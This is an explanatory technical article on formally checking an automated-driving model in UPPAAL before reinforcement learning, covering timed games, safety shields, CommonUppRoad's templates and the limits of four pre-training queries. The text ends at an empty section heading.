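# Model checking a driving scenario before reinforcement learning

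## Reinforcement learning, model checking and shields in automated driving

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers use the technique to train software that decides when a car should brake, turn or change lane. Model checking comes from formal methods, a field that applies mathematical proof to hardware and software. An engineer describes a system as a mathematical model and states a property it should have, and a program then searches the model for violations.

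A pre-training check combines model checking with reinforcement learning by formally analysing the road scene, the vehicle and its controller before the agent has learned anything. If the analysis shows that no safe manoeuvre is possible in the scene, training cannot produce one, and the engineer has to change the model first. Rong Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, calls this step model pre-analysis and argues that most studies neglect it.

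### Learning to drive by trial and error

highway-env is a collection of simulated driving tasks with a common Python interface between the learning program and the road. Its catalogue, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists ten of them, including a roundabout, a parking space and a junction without traffic lights. In the task that the Farama Foundation's *Highway* describes, the agent drives one car, the ego vehicle, along a four-lane highway among 50 others.

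The state of the traffic is the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the cars around it. Once a second, the agent picks one of five actions: move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The time between two choices is the decision period, during which the simulation moves the cars fifteen times. The agent receives a reward after every action. An episode, one complete attempt at the task, lasts 40 seconds unless a crash ends it sooner. Then the road resets and the agent starts again.

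The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* gives the usual form of the reward:

R(s, a) = w₁ · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − w₂ · collision

Here v is the speed of the ego vehicle, and "collision" equals 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. In the highway task, w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 1, and the speed range is 20 to 30 metres per second, with a small bonus for keeping to the right. A second at 25 metres per second therefore gives a reward of 0.2, and a second at full speed gives 0.4, before the software rescales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The formula's designers deliberately left out a term for keeping a distance. They expect the vehicle to learn to keep a safe gap because the car in front might brake at any time.

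A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) determines how much less later rewards count.

Q-learning is a common way to find such a policy. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action: its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program moves the entry part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

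Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. For example, if an entry is 2.0, the reward is 0.4, the highest entry for the next state is 3.0 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.4 + 2.7 = 3.1. With α at 0.5, the entry rises to 2.55. After training, the policy picks the action with the highest entry in each state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

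Neither the table nor the network comes with a safety guarantee. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain that during exploration the agent has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of them do harm. Even after training, when the agent takes only the actions it has learned to favour, it may choose an unsafe one. A penalty for crashing does not guarantee safety either, because the agent can trade it off against other rewards. Under the default weights of the highway task, a crash in the last second of an episode reduces the total reward by as much as driving for two and a half seconds at the lowest speed in the range instead of the highest.

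Training also covers only the situations that happen to come up. The episodes may be too few to reach every branch of the model, as *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) points out, or the reward function may be at fault. Better algorithms have not removed the problem. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) still describes deep reinforcement learning as vulnerable to occasional catastrophic failures without additional safeguards.

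### Searching a model for errors

A model checker takes a model and a property. The model defines a system's possible states and the transitions between them. For driving, the property is usually a safety property, which rules out bad events such as the ego vehicle colliding or leaving the road. The checker starts from the initial state, visits every reachable state, and tests the property in each. If the search finishes without a violation, the property holds in all runs of the model, including those that no tester would have thought of. If there is a violation, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps from the initial state to the bad state, which an engineer can replay to find the cause.

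An existence check uses the same search to determine whether the model has at least one safe run. Unlike a check that every run is safe, it can return a yes after finding one example, but it must complete the search to return a no.

Symbolic model checking is exhaustive. It represents sets of states as formulas and returns a verdict of true or false. Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and estimates the probability of failure from the number of runs in which the property fails, so it gives no proof. According to the documentation of UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, this is acceptable because the method needs only a model that a computer can simulate and can approximate undecidable problems, for which no algorithm can settle every case. Some doubt remains, since even a hundred simulated runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability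 of about 3 per cent (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05).

UPPAAL is named after Uppsala and Aalborg, the universities where it began. It was first released in 1995, according to *Developing UPPAAL over 15 years* by Behrmann, David and colleagues. UPPAAL's feature list says that version 5 combines symbolic and statistical model checking, controller construction and optimisation by learning in one program. An engineer can therefore prove a property of a driving model and train an agent on that same model.

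### A left turn as a timed game

Whether a manoeuvre is safe often depends on a matter of seconds, but a plain diagram of states and transitions does not represent time. A timed automaton adds clocks, variables that all increase at the same rate as time passes. Silicon Austria Labs (2024) defines it as a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I). L is a set of locations, l₀ the initial location, C a set of clocks, A a set of actions and E a set of edges between locations. Each edge has an action, a condition on the clocks (the guard) and a list of clocks to reset to zero. The last element, I, assigns each location an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold while the automaton stays there.

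In one example scenario, the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of one oncoming car. Its automaton has the locations Waiting, Turning and Done, and a clock x that resets to zero when the turn begins. The edge from Turning to Done has the guard x ≥ 3, and Turning has the invariant x ≤ 4, so the turn takes between three and four seconds. The oncoming car has its own automaton, with a clock y that starts at zero. This car starts in Approaching, moves to Crossing at some time between y = 5 and y = 7, and moves to Gone one second later. A collision is any state with the ego vehicle in Turning and the oncoming car in Crossing.

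A state of the whole model consists of the current locations and the values of the clocks and any other variables. According to the UPPAAL documentation, the model can leave a state by a delay, in which time passes and the clocks increase, or by an action, in which an automaton follows an edge.

The model becomes a timed game when its moves are divided between the controller and the environment. The controller chooses when to start the turn, and the environment determines how long the turn lasts and when the other car arrives. UPPAAL draws the controller's edges as solid lines and the environment's as dashed lines. A strategy gives one or more allowed actions in each state, and it is winning if the property holds whatever the environment does.

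The left turn is simple enough to solve by hand. If the ego vehicle starts before y reaches 1, it finishes before y reaches 5, and the other car cannot hit it. If it starts between 1 and 4, the outcome depends on the environment, which determines how long the turn takes and when the other car arrives. If it starts after 4 while the other car is still approaching, every run ends in a collision. The winning strategy is to start within the first second or wait until the other car has gone. An existence check that begins with the ego vehicle already turning at y = 2 would still succeed, since some runs from there are safe, but no strategy can guarantee safety from that position.

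Clocks take real values, so even this tiny game has infinitely many states. UPPAAL therefore groups clock values into zones, such as all values of y from 0 up to 1, and searches the zones. CISTER's *TA modelling* explains that this turns the infinite system into a finite symbolic one, in which an algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable.

A finite model can still have an enormous number of states. If one car has a thousand combinations of position and speed, two cars have a million between them and five have 10¹⁵. This growth, called state-space explosion, is the main practical limit on exhaustive methods. Gu and colleagues encountered it in their driving models, where the time to compute a safe strategy grew exponentially with the number of time steps. Könighofer and colleagues say current shielding methods can handle billions of states and warn that real applications may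 involve far more.

### Shields

Solving such a game also produces a shield, a strategy that safeguards learning by permitting only actions from which safety can be kept. For models that advance in discrete steps, Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that works backward from the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. It adds every state in which the environment can answer any action by the agent with a move into the set, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The final set includes many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but from which the environment can force the agent into an unsafe state. All other states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

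For the left turn, the shield would allow the ego vehicle to start during the first second, forbid it from starting while the other car might still interfere, and allow it again afterwards. The shield would also allow the ego vehicle to wait forever, which is safe but means never completing the turn. Reinforcement learning is therefore used to find an efficient choice among the safe ones.

Exhaustive search is sound, meaning that any strategy it returns is correct for the model, and complete, meaning that it finds a correct strategy whenever one exists. Reinforcement learning is neither, so Gu and colleagues compute the safe strategy first and then restrict learning to the actions that strategy permits.

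The computation happens offline, from a safety model that leaves out whatever is irrelevant to safety. Enforcement happens online, at every decision. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the two main forms by means of a risk function. The risk of an action a in a state s is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. With δ as the highest acceptable risk, a pre-shield hands the agent a list before it chooses:

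σ_pre(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}

A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen an action a in state s. If risk(s, a) ≤ δ, the shield returns a unchanged. Otherwise it returns a replacement f(s, a), which might be braking or the least risky action available.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm because it overwrites the agent's action. However, this can confuse the learning if the program credits rewards to the wrong action. If the agent chose to accelerate and the shield braked, the program has to record the resulting reward for braking.

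When δ is zero, the guarantee is absolute. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) add that such a shield is maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose policy is already safe. They prove that a shield cannot combine the safety guarantee with maximal permissiveness once some risk is acceptable.

In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the risk of failure over four steps must be at most 0.1, and in each step the agent can take either a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. A shield that considers only future risk permits the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose harmless actions from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent. A threshold on single actions therefore does not guarantee the same bound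 for the whole journey.

An absolute guarantee holds only if the model is correct. A shield can keep the ego vehicle out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot correct a camera system that has misclassified a lorry as open sky.

### Where formal analysis can enter

Before training, there is no policy yet, so the analysis examines only the model. It determines whether the task can be done safely at all, and whether the software's information about the road is precise and updated often enough for driving. This depends on how the software rounds its numbers and on the sensing period, which is the time between two sensor readings. The analysis can also include trying to compute a shield, because a failed attempt shows that the environment can force a violation in the model.

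Gu takes the road scenes for his checks from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion planning benchmarks. Each benchmark combines a scenario, a vehicle model with its parameters and a cost function. Almost 4,000 of the scenarios come from real driving. The CommonUppRoad software translates scenarios into timed games for UPPAAL.

During training, a shield constrains each action so that the agent can explore without breaking the safety property. If the model is accurate, the property holds from the first episode, when the policy is still close to random.

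Analysis of a trained policy is narrower, since it checks only whether that particular policy satisfies the property. Pranger and Könighofer include in this category tools such as COOL-MC, which verify policies but do not intervene in their actions. Gu and colleagues tried the approach in UPPAAL. They trained a policy without a shield, then checked whether it avoided collisions and reached the goal. If it failed, they increased the number of episodes and trained again. The final round of learning took less time than an exhaustive search for a safe strategy, but all the rounds together could take longer than the search.

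After training, the shield can stay in place on the road to check whether the next action is safe in the current state. For this, Pranger and Könighofer also require a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the safety model, dropping irrelevant details and rounding continuous values where the model is coarser. If the function picks the wrong state, the shield applies the rule for that state instead of the one for the car's actual situation. The car may also reach a state where the model offers no safe action, so the designer has to choose a fallback in advance, such as braking or taking the least risky action left.

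## Turning a road scene into a model that can be checked

The left turn in the previous section fitted into two small automata because it left out the cars' positions and shapes. A CommonRoad scene contains both, along with lane boundaries, speeds and headings, and UPPAAL needs all of it in a form it can search. Gu and colleagues also use a left turn as their running example. The ego vehicle approaches a junction with several lanes and other traffic, and has to turn left safely into a goal area. With CommonUppRoad, the engineer works in Python and does not have to write the timed game by hand.

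### Lanes, obstacles and the goal

CommonRoad stores each scene in an XML file, a structured text file that CommonRoad's Python package can read, write and display. The road consists of lanelets, short drivable segments that join into lanes. Each lanelet's left and right boundaries are lists of points joined by straight lines. Obstacles have a type, such as car, bicycle or pedestrian, and a shape. For a moving obstacle, the file can also give its position, heading and speed at each time step. A planning problem specifies where the ego vehicle starts and which region it has to reach.

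CommonUppRoad writes the lanelets, the static obstacles and the goal as constants in the C-like language that UPPAAL uses for data. This keeps the search smaller because a model checker only has to store what can change in each state it visits, and lane boundaries never change. Forty lanelets therefore take no more memory per state than four, although testing a position against them takes longer.

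Two functions use these constants to define safety. The function offroad() calculates the corners of the ego vehicle from its position, heading and size, and tests whether they lie inside the lanes. It goes through the whole road network each time, which Gu and colleagues admit is inefficient and not always necessary. The test can also miss a traffic island that juts out between two corners, because the car can overlap the island while all four corners are still on the road.

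The function collide() represents each vehicle as a series of circles and reports a collision if the smallest distance between a circle centre on the ego vehicle and one on the other vehicle is below a fixed margin. Circles make the calculation simple, since the angle between the cars does not matter, but they fit a car badly. To cover a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide with three equal circles, each circle needs a radius of about 1.17 metres, so the margin must be about 2.34 metres to rule out all contact. Two such cars standing side by side with half a metre between them have centres 2.3 metres apart, so collide() would report a collision. A smaller margin avoids that false alarm but can miss contact between two corners.

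Gu and colleagues converted ten scenes, from simple to complex. All ten models passed UPPAAL's syntax check, and an existence check found a safe run in each. This shows that the converter produces well-formed models, but a syntax check cannot determine whether a model's geometry matches the scene's.

### Five templates

In the first version of CommonUppRoad, the ego vehicle read its sensors and chose an action at the same moment, at the end of every period. It had only two speeds for turning. Gu revised the templates so that sensing and deciding can happen at different rates and the vehicle has a finer choice of actions. Timer, Controller and Action model the ego vehicle's software, Dynamics models its motion, and Obstacle models another road user.

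Timer sends Controller the signal s to read the sensors and the signal d to choose an action. It waits in a location called S1 for a fixed time and then moves to S2, an urgent location, which means that no time may pass there. From S2 it can either send s and return directly to S1, or send s, move to another urgent location, S3, and send d on its way back to S1. Controller therefore takes a fresh reading before every decision. Two constants, C1 and C2, distinguish the sensing period from the decision period. If the sensing period is one time unit and the decision period is two, Timer sends s after the first unit, s and d after the second, s after the third, and so on.

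Using separate periods for readings and decisions makes the search smaller. Readings must be frequent to detect a collision, but each decision multiplies the number of futures that UPPAAL has to follow. With five possible actions, ten decisions produce about 9.8 million sequences of actions, while five decisions over the same stretch of time produce 3,125.

When Controller receives s, it stays in its initial location and runs sense(), the function that updates the software's record of the car. When it receives d, it moves to a committed location. According to the UPPAAL manual, a committed location stops time, as an urgent one does, and also requires the model's next transition to start from a committed location. Controller then calls an action by its number and waits in an urgent location. The Action automaton with that number is now in a committed location, so it must finish without interruption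 before Controller can continue.

The strength of the action, such as how sharply to turn, is chosen on the edge that returns Action to its starting point. The diagram shows this as a single edge labelled a:int[D,U]. In UPPAAL, this label allows any whole number from D to U, so the one edge stands for many transitions, and an exhaustive search has to try them all.

Dynamics contains the position (x, y), speed v, acceleration acc and heading head of the ego vehicle. Written out, its equations are:

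x′ = v · cos(head), y′ = v · sin(head), v′ = acc, acc′ = jerk, head′ = turn

The prime marks a rate of change. The action sets the last two rates, which are the jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and the turning rate.

Only Obstacle's position changes continuously. It follows a path from the scene file and switches instantly to a new speed and heading at each waypoint.

### Why UPPAAL cannot search continuous motion

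Dynamics is a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose variables follow differential equations between its jumps. In a timed automaton, the only such variables are clocks, and an algorithm can always decide whether the automaton can reach a given state. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, makes this problem undecidable. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple programs that can nevertheless carry out any computation. It translates the question of whether such a machine ever halts into the question of whether an automaton with a stopwatch reaches a certain state. Since no algorithm can answer the first question for every machine, none can answer the second for every such automaton.

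Some hybrid automata remain decidable. Henzinger and colleagues describe a class in which each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds. A model in this class must never compare variables that have different bounds on their rates, and it must give a variable a new value whenever those bounds change. A driving model breaks both rules, because measuring the gap between two cars requires comparing positions that change at different rates, and a car's position does not jump to a new value when the driver brakes. Henzinger and colleagues guarantee that the search terminates for their restricted class, and since 2025 UPPAAL Coshy has computed shields for hybrid dynamics. Gu's conclusion from the undecidability, that no model checker supports exhaustive verification of hybrid automata, is therefore too broad. However, UPPAAL's ordinary symbolic search does not help with the equations in Dynamics.

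UPPAAL deals with the difficulty by leaving such variables out of the search. In Gu's model, the five variables in Dynamics are hybrid clocks, which can change at any rate an equation gives them. Statistical model checking simulates them numerically. Symbolic model checking ignores them, so a model meant for both kinds of check cannot use them in guards or invariants, where they would affect its behavior. Ordinary decimal variables, of the type "double", do not solve the problem. According to the UPPAAL manual, the symbolic engine ignores them too, "which can lead to unexpected results".

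If the ego vehicle's motion were modeled only with hybrid clocks, a symbolic search would have no motion to examine. UPPAAL could not compute a shield either, because the actions would not affect any state it stores.

### Decimals as integers

Gu's solution is to keep a second copy of the vehicle's state in whole numbers. Each decimal becomes an integer multiplied by a fixed power of ten:

value = integer × 10^exponent

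With an exponent of −4, the integer 21200 stands for 2.12. The function i2d converts an integer to a decimal, and d2i converts a decimal to an integer, losing any digits beyond the fourth decimal place.

Using more decimal places can require wider integer ranges. An UPPAAL integer runs from −32,768 to 32,767 unless the engineer declares otherwise, and the check aborts if a value leaves its range. At four decimal places, the default range ends at 3.2767. If distances are in metres, that is less than the length of a car, so a model of a junction has to declare wider ranges. The number of actions can also grow, because a turning rate between −0.5 and 0.5 has 11 possible values at one decimal place and 10,001 at four, unless the engineer narrows the choice.

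The function sense() keeps the integers up to date. At each reading, it first converts the stored position, speed, acceleration and heading to decimals. It then divides the sensing period C1 into 1/G equal steps, where G is a fraction that the engineer sets in advance. Each step lasts u = C1 · G, and in each step the function makes five updates in this order:

acc ← acc + jerk · u

head ← head + turn · u

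v ← v + acc · u

x ← x + v · cos(head) · u

y ← y + v · sin(head) · u

After the last step, it converts the results back to integers, and collide() and offroad() use these until the next reading. (Gu's printed algorithm puts the jerk and the turning rate into these lines as raw integers, but his text requires their conversion to decimals first.)

This procedure is numerical integration, which replaces a smooth curve with short straight pieces. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second without accelerating, and the chosen action sets the jerk to 2 metres per second cubed. The sensing period is one second and G is 0.25, so there are four steps. The accelerations after each step are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the speeds are 10.125, 10.375, 10.75 and 11.25. The car moves 10.625 metres, which sense() stores as 106250. The exact distance is 10.33 metres. The algorithm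 overshoots because it applies the speed at the end of each step to the whole step. With a hundred steps, it would give 10.34 metres.

Despite its name, sense() calculates where the car should be now from the integers it stored last time. It does not consult the position in Dynamics, which the symbolic search has dropped. Rounding and integration errors therefore carry over from one reading to the next, whereas a real position sensor takes a new measurement each time. Gu uses statistical model checking to see how large the gap between the integers and the hybrid clocks becomes, since a simulated run contains both.

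The function also does its arithmetic with doubles, which UPPAAL's symbolic engine ignores, according to the manual. The doubles are only working values inside the function, and the results are stored as integers, so the warning may not apply. Gu does not discuss this. Anyone who reuses the templates would be wise to run a symbolic check on a case with a known answer first.

### What the proof is about

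UPPAAL's proof that the ego vehicle never collides applies only to the integers in the model. These stay the same between two readings, so collide() effectively tests the cars only at the moments of sensing. At 10 metres per second and one reading a second, the ego vehicle moves more than two car lengths between tests and could clip another vehicle without any state in the model showing a collision. Gu acknowledges that when the integers are too far from the simulated motion, a path or shield that the symbolic search finds safe may be unsafe in the real scene. A crash between two sets of rounded positions may also be only a near miss in continuous motion.

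The model also simplifies the traffic by letting Obstacle change its speed and heading instantly at a waypoint, which no real car can do. Gu defends this by arguing that a digital controller receives only periodic snapshots of other vehicles anyway, and that leaving out the detail between snapshots makes the search easier.

The fixed path is a more serious restriction. CommonRoad can also describe vehicles that react to others, and traffic whose behaviour is unknown, using either probabilities or the area a vehicle might occupy. But the Obstacle template follows one predefined trajectory, so the oncoming car neither brakes nor swerves if the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. This leaves the environment in the timed game with very few choices, so a winning strategy has little variation to handle. Gu notes that a modeller can easily add random behaviour, such as uncertain speeds, but his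 paper does not pursue it.

The ego vehicle is simplified too. Its equations leave out tyres and road grip and do not tie the turning rate to the speed, so a stationary car could turn on the spot unless another part of the model prevents it. The model also leaves out perception errors, such as a false reading or a failure to detect a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. Gu and colleagues point out that UPPAAL can represent these errors as random or arbitrary events that the controller cannot control, but they leave planning with such errors to future work.

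### Bringing a strategy back to CommonRoad

UPPAAL's strategies are hard to interpret as driving behaviour because they are large collections of states, actions and scores. CommonUppRoad can turn a learned strategy into a controller that runs in Python. UPPAAL stores a learned strategy as one tree per action. Each branch splits the states at a value of one variable, such as a speed of 8 metres per second, and each leaf gives the action's estimated return for the states that reach it.

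The conversion merges these into a single decision tree. It sorts the leaves of all the trees by their estimated return and starts with the highest. No other leaf has a higher value, so that leaf's action must be the best one throughout its region. The program adds the region to the new tree with that action, then goes through the remaining leaves in order, adding only the part of each region that earlier leaves have not covered. The finished tree returns one action for any state, and CommonRoad's reinforcement learning tools can call it at every step of a simulation. The simulation uses CommonRoad's vehicle model instead of the integer model in UPPAAL, so a proof about the integer model does not automatically apply to it.

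The simpler method is to animate the drive. UPPAAL simulates the model under the strategy and records the ego vehicle's position, heading, speed and acceleration at a series of moments. CommonUppRoad adds these records to the scene file as a trajectory and produces the animation. CommonRoad's drivability checker, a separate program, can then test the same trajectory for collisions and for leaving the road, so the engineer can check the conversion without relying on collide() or offroad(). This check covers only the runs that UPPAAL sampled. Gu and colleagues suggest collecting every trajectory that a strategy allows by recording the states and actions that the model checker visits during an exhaustive verification, but they have not built this into the tool.

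## Four checks before training and what each answer proves

Once CommonUppRoad has converted a scene, the engineer can run four UPPAAL queries on the model before training starts, which Gu labels Qa to Qd. Qa estimates how often the software's integers drift away from the simulated motion. The other three are symbolic and use only the integers. Qb searches for a safe run, Qc for a run to the goal, and Qd for a shield.

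### Qa: drift between the integers and the motion

Gu prints the first query as

`Pr[<=MAXT]{fabs(cv - i2d(iv)) >= THD}`

The variable cv is a hybrid clock, such as the ego vehicle's position, and iv is the software's integer for the same quantity, which i2d converts back to a decimal. The function fabs takes the absolute value of the difference. THD is the smallest difference that counts as an error, and MAXT is the time limit. The query estimates the probability that the software's value is wrong by at least THD at some moment within MAXT.

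The printed formula has no symbol for "at some moment". In UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, the condition stands in round brackets after either `<>` (at some moment) or `[]` (at every moment), so the working version is probably

`Pr[<=MAXT](<> fabs(cv - i2d(iv)) >= THD)`

Even when every reading is perfect, the stored values drift from the actual ones between readings. If the ego vehicle is closing on the car in front at 4 metres per second and reads its sensors every half second, the stored gap is 2 metres too long just before each new reading. With THD at 1 metre, every run that contains such an approach counts as an error. Gu also uses the distance to the car in front as his example, and takes a large difference between the stored and actual distances as a sign that the sensing period is too long.

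Qa returns a confidence interval. By default, UPPAAL uses 95 per cent confidence and a precision of plus or minus five percentage points. The number of runs this takes depends on the probability and is highest, at 411, when the probability is close to one half, according to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*. If no run shows an error, 36 runs are enough, because the exact interval then extends from 0 to 9.7 per cent. A clean result at the default settings therefore doesn't rule out drift in almost one drive in ten. For a tighter bound, an engineer can request more precision or test directly whether the probability is below a limit such as 1 per cent, which takes fewer runs than estimating the probability with comparable precision.

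The runs also sample random driving. Gu notes that UPPAAL gives open choices equal probability in statistical runs. With 11 possible turning rates, the sharpest left turn comes up five times in a row in about one in 160,000 sequences of five choices. A trained policy might do that in every episode, and the integration errors in a long, sharp turn may be larger than in the sampled runs, so it makes sense to repeat Qa on the shielded or trained model.

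An earlier method by Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues addresses the same gap with a proof. It replaces the vehicle's continuous motion with a discrete-time overapproximation, a simpler model that covers everything the vehicle can do and possibly some things it cannot. If the simpler model never collides, the vehicle never does either. Qa is easier to run but doesn't give this guarantee.

### Qb: one safe run

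`E[] !collide() && !offroad()`

`E` means "there is a run", `[]` means "in every state of it", and `!` means "not". The query checks whether there is a run in which the ego vehicle never collides and never leaves the road. To find one, UPPAAL may choose the moves of the other traffic as well as those of the ego vehicle. If no such run exists even when the other traffic cooperates, training is pointless.

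A yes proves much less, because the ego vehicle may stand still throughout the safe run if the model allows it. The run may also be short. In the ten scenes Gu and colleagues converted, the model returned to its initial state at time ten, so a safe run had to last only ten time units before it could repeat.

A modelling mistake can make Qb succeed. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, a run that gets stuck satisfies `E[]` as long as all its states are safe. Qb therefore succeeds if a wrong guard freezes the model one second before an unavoidable crash. The query `A[] not deadlock` would expose the mistake, because it is true only if the model never gets stuck.

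### Qc: a run to the goal

`E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()`

The function goal() returns true when the ego vehicle is in the goal area. In Qc, `E<>` means that some run contains a state in which the whole condition holds. It places no condition on earlier states, so the formula is weaker than Gu's description of Qc as a check for a path that reaches the destination safely.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a one-lane road, and the goal lies beyond it. The equations of motion allow the ego vehicle to drive through the lorry. When it arrives, it is on the road, in the goal area and no longer touching anything, so Qc succeeds. Qb succeeds too, because the ego vehicle can brake and wait behind the lorry, and a shield exists for the same reason. All three symbolic queries succeed even though no safe route to the goal exists, which is the case Qc was supposed to catch.

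The formula would work if the model recorded collisions, but nothing in the five published templates does this. The functions collide() and offroad() use only current positions, and no template shows a variable for past crashes or a location that ends the run after one. Gu's reward automaton, the state machine that scores the driving, lowers the safety score after a collision and lets the run continue. The query can't record collisions either, because UPPAAL does not allow a state condition to change a variable. Gu's paper names two more functions, can() and act(), without giving their code, so the model behind his experiments could still record a crash there. Anyone who reuses Qc should test it on a blocked road first.

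A no from Qc still proves that the ego vehicle cannot reach the goal area safely, because the vehicle cannot reach it even when the query ignores earlier crashes.

The simplest repair is a true-or-false variable, crashed, which starts as false. After each reading, the model sets it to true if collide() or offroad() returns true, and clears it only when the whole model resets. The corrected query is

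`E<> goal() && !crashed`

The extra variable can at most double the number of states. An engineer who already has a shield can instead run `E<> goal() under safe`, where `safe` is the stored strategy. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* allows this restriction, which removes every run with a collision. However, this query can't serve as a quick check before computing the shield, because it needs the shield to run.

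Neither repair guarantees arrival, since both still look for one favourable run. For a guarantee, UPPAAL has a different kind of query. With "ok" short for !collide() && !offroad(), it is

`control: A[ ok U (ok && goal()) ]`

The U stands for "until". According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, a query of this form computes a strategy that maintains safety until the ego vehicle reaches the goal, which it must do whatever the traffic does. Gu's four queries do not include this one, so even four good answers do not show whether the ego vehicle can always complete its task.

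### Qd: a shield

`strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()`

`A[]` means "in every state of every run", and `control` makes UPPAAL search for a strategy that keeps the condition true whatever the environment does. If UPPAAL finds one, it stores the strategy as `safe` for use as a shield in training.

Qb and Qd contain the same safety condition and differ in who chooses the traffic's moves:

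Qb: there are a strategy σ and a traffic behaviour e for which the run is safe.

Qd: there is a strategy σ for which the run is safe under every traffic behaviour e.

If a strategy is safe under every behaviour, it is safe under any one of them, so success in Qd implies success in Qb. A failed Qb therefore rules out a shield, but a successful Qb does not guarantee one, because the safe run may depend on other drivers cooperating.

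A failed search for a strategy means only that no strategy is safe against everything the traffic might do. Gu and colleagues write that it means the model has no safe path. That stronger claim is correct when the traffic can behave in only one way, for instance when every other vehicle follows a fixed trajectory at fixed times. Qb and Qd then always give the same result. Both queries succeeded in all ten of their scenes.

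Following another car shows how much the two can differ. Larsen (2017), one of UPPAAL's developers, uses this situation to explain safe strategies: a car called Ego must never crash into a car called Front, no matter what Front does. A car travelling at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If both cars are driving at 20 metres per second, and Ego can brake at 5 metres per second squared and Front at up to 8, then Ego needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, while Front can stop in as little as 400/16 = 25 metres.

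With a gap of 10 metres, Qb succeeds because UPPAAL only has to find one run in which Front and Ego both keep their speeds and the gap stays at 10 metres throughout.

Qd fails. If Front brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 2.5 seconds. Even if Ego starts braking at the same instant, it is still moving at 7.5 metres per second when Front stops. Ego then needs 5.6 metres to stop but has only 0.6, so it hits Front at about 7 metres per second. Every other choice, such as braking later or more gently, makes the crash worse.

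To be safe, Ego needs a gap of at least 40 − 25 = 15 metres and has to brake at once. At exactly 15 metres the bumpers touch as Ego stops, so a model with a safety margin needs a larger gap. Comparing stopping distances is enough here because Ego brakes more weakly than Front, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that this comparison can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. The rear car's calculated stopping point can then be behind the front car's even though the two would have collided while braking.

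A real controller cannot react instantly. The usual way to include the delay comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the Intel company Mobileye. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives its minimum distance, which in simpler symbols is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r and b_f their braking rates, ρ the response time, and a the rear car's maximum acceleration. With ρ at zero, the formula gives 15 metres again. With a response time of one second and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it gives 44.4 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car may do anything during the response time, so the rule must assume the worst case, full acceleration.

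In the timed game, the delay comes from the decision period. Gu's Timer first signals Ego to decide at the end of the first period, and if Ego was not accelerating at the start, it keeps its speed until then. With one decision a second, Ego can travel 20 metres before it brakes, so it needs a gap of 15 + 20 = 35 metres. With a decision every half second, it needs 25 metres. For the same cars and brakes and a starting gap of 30 metres, Qd fails with the one-second period and succeeds with the half-second period.

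No decision period makes a gap of 10 metres safe, because even an instant reaction is too late. A stronger braking action can make it safe. If Ego brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 33.3 metres, and a gap of 8.3 metres is enough with an instant reaction.

The answer to Qd also depends on what the modeller lets Front do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the original RSS paper, requires the rear car to be ready for "unexpected, yet reasonable, braking". In the example, "reasonable" means no more than 8 metres per second squared. If Front could stop instantly, as an obstacle in Gu's templates can at a waypoint, Ego would need a gap of 40 metres even if it reacted instantly. If Front followed a fixed trajectory with no braking, Qd would succeed with a gap of 10 metres, and the resulting shield would let Ego stay that close, which is correct for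 the model but dangerous on any road where drivers brake.

### What to change after each answer

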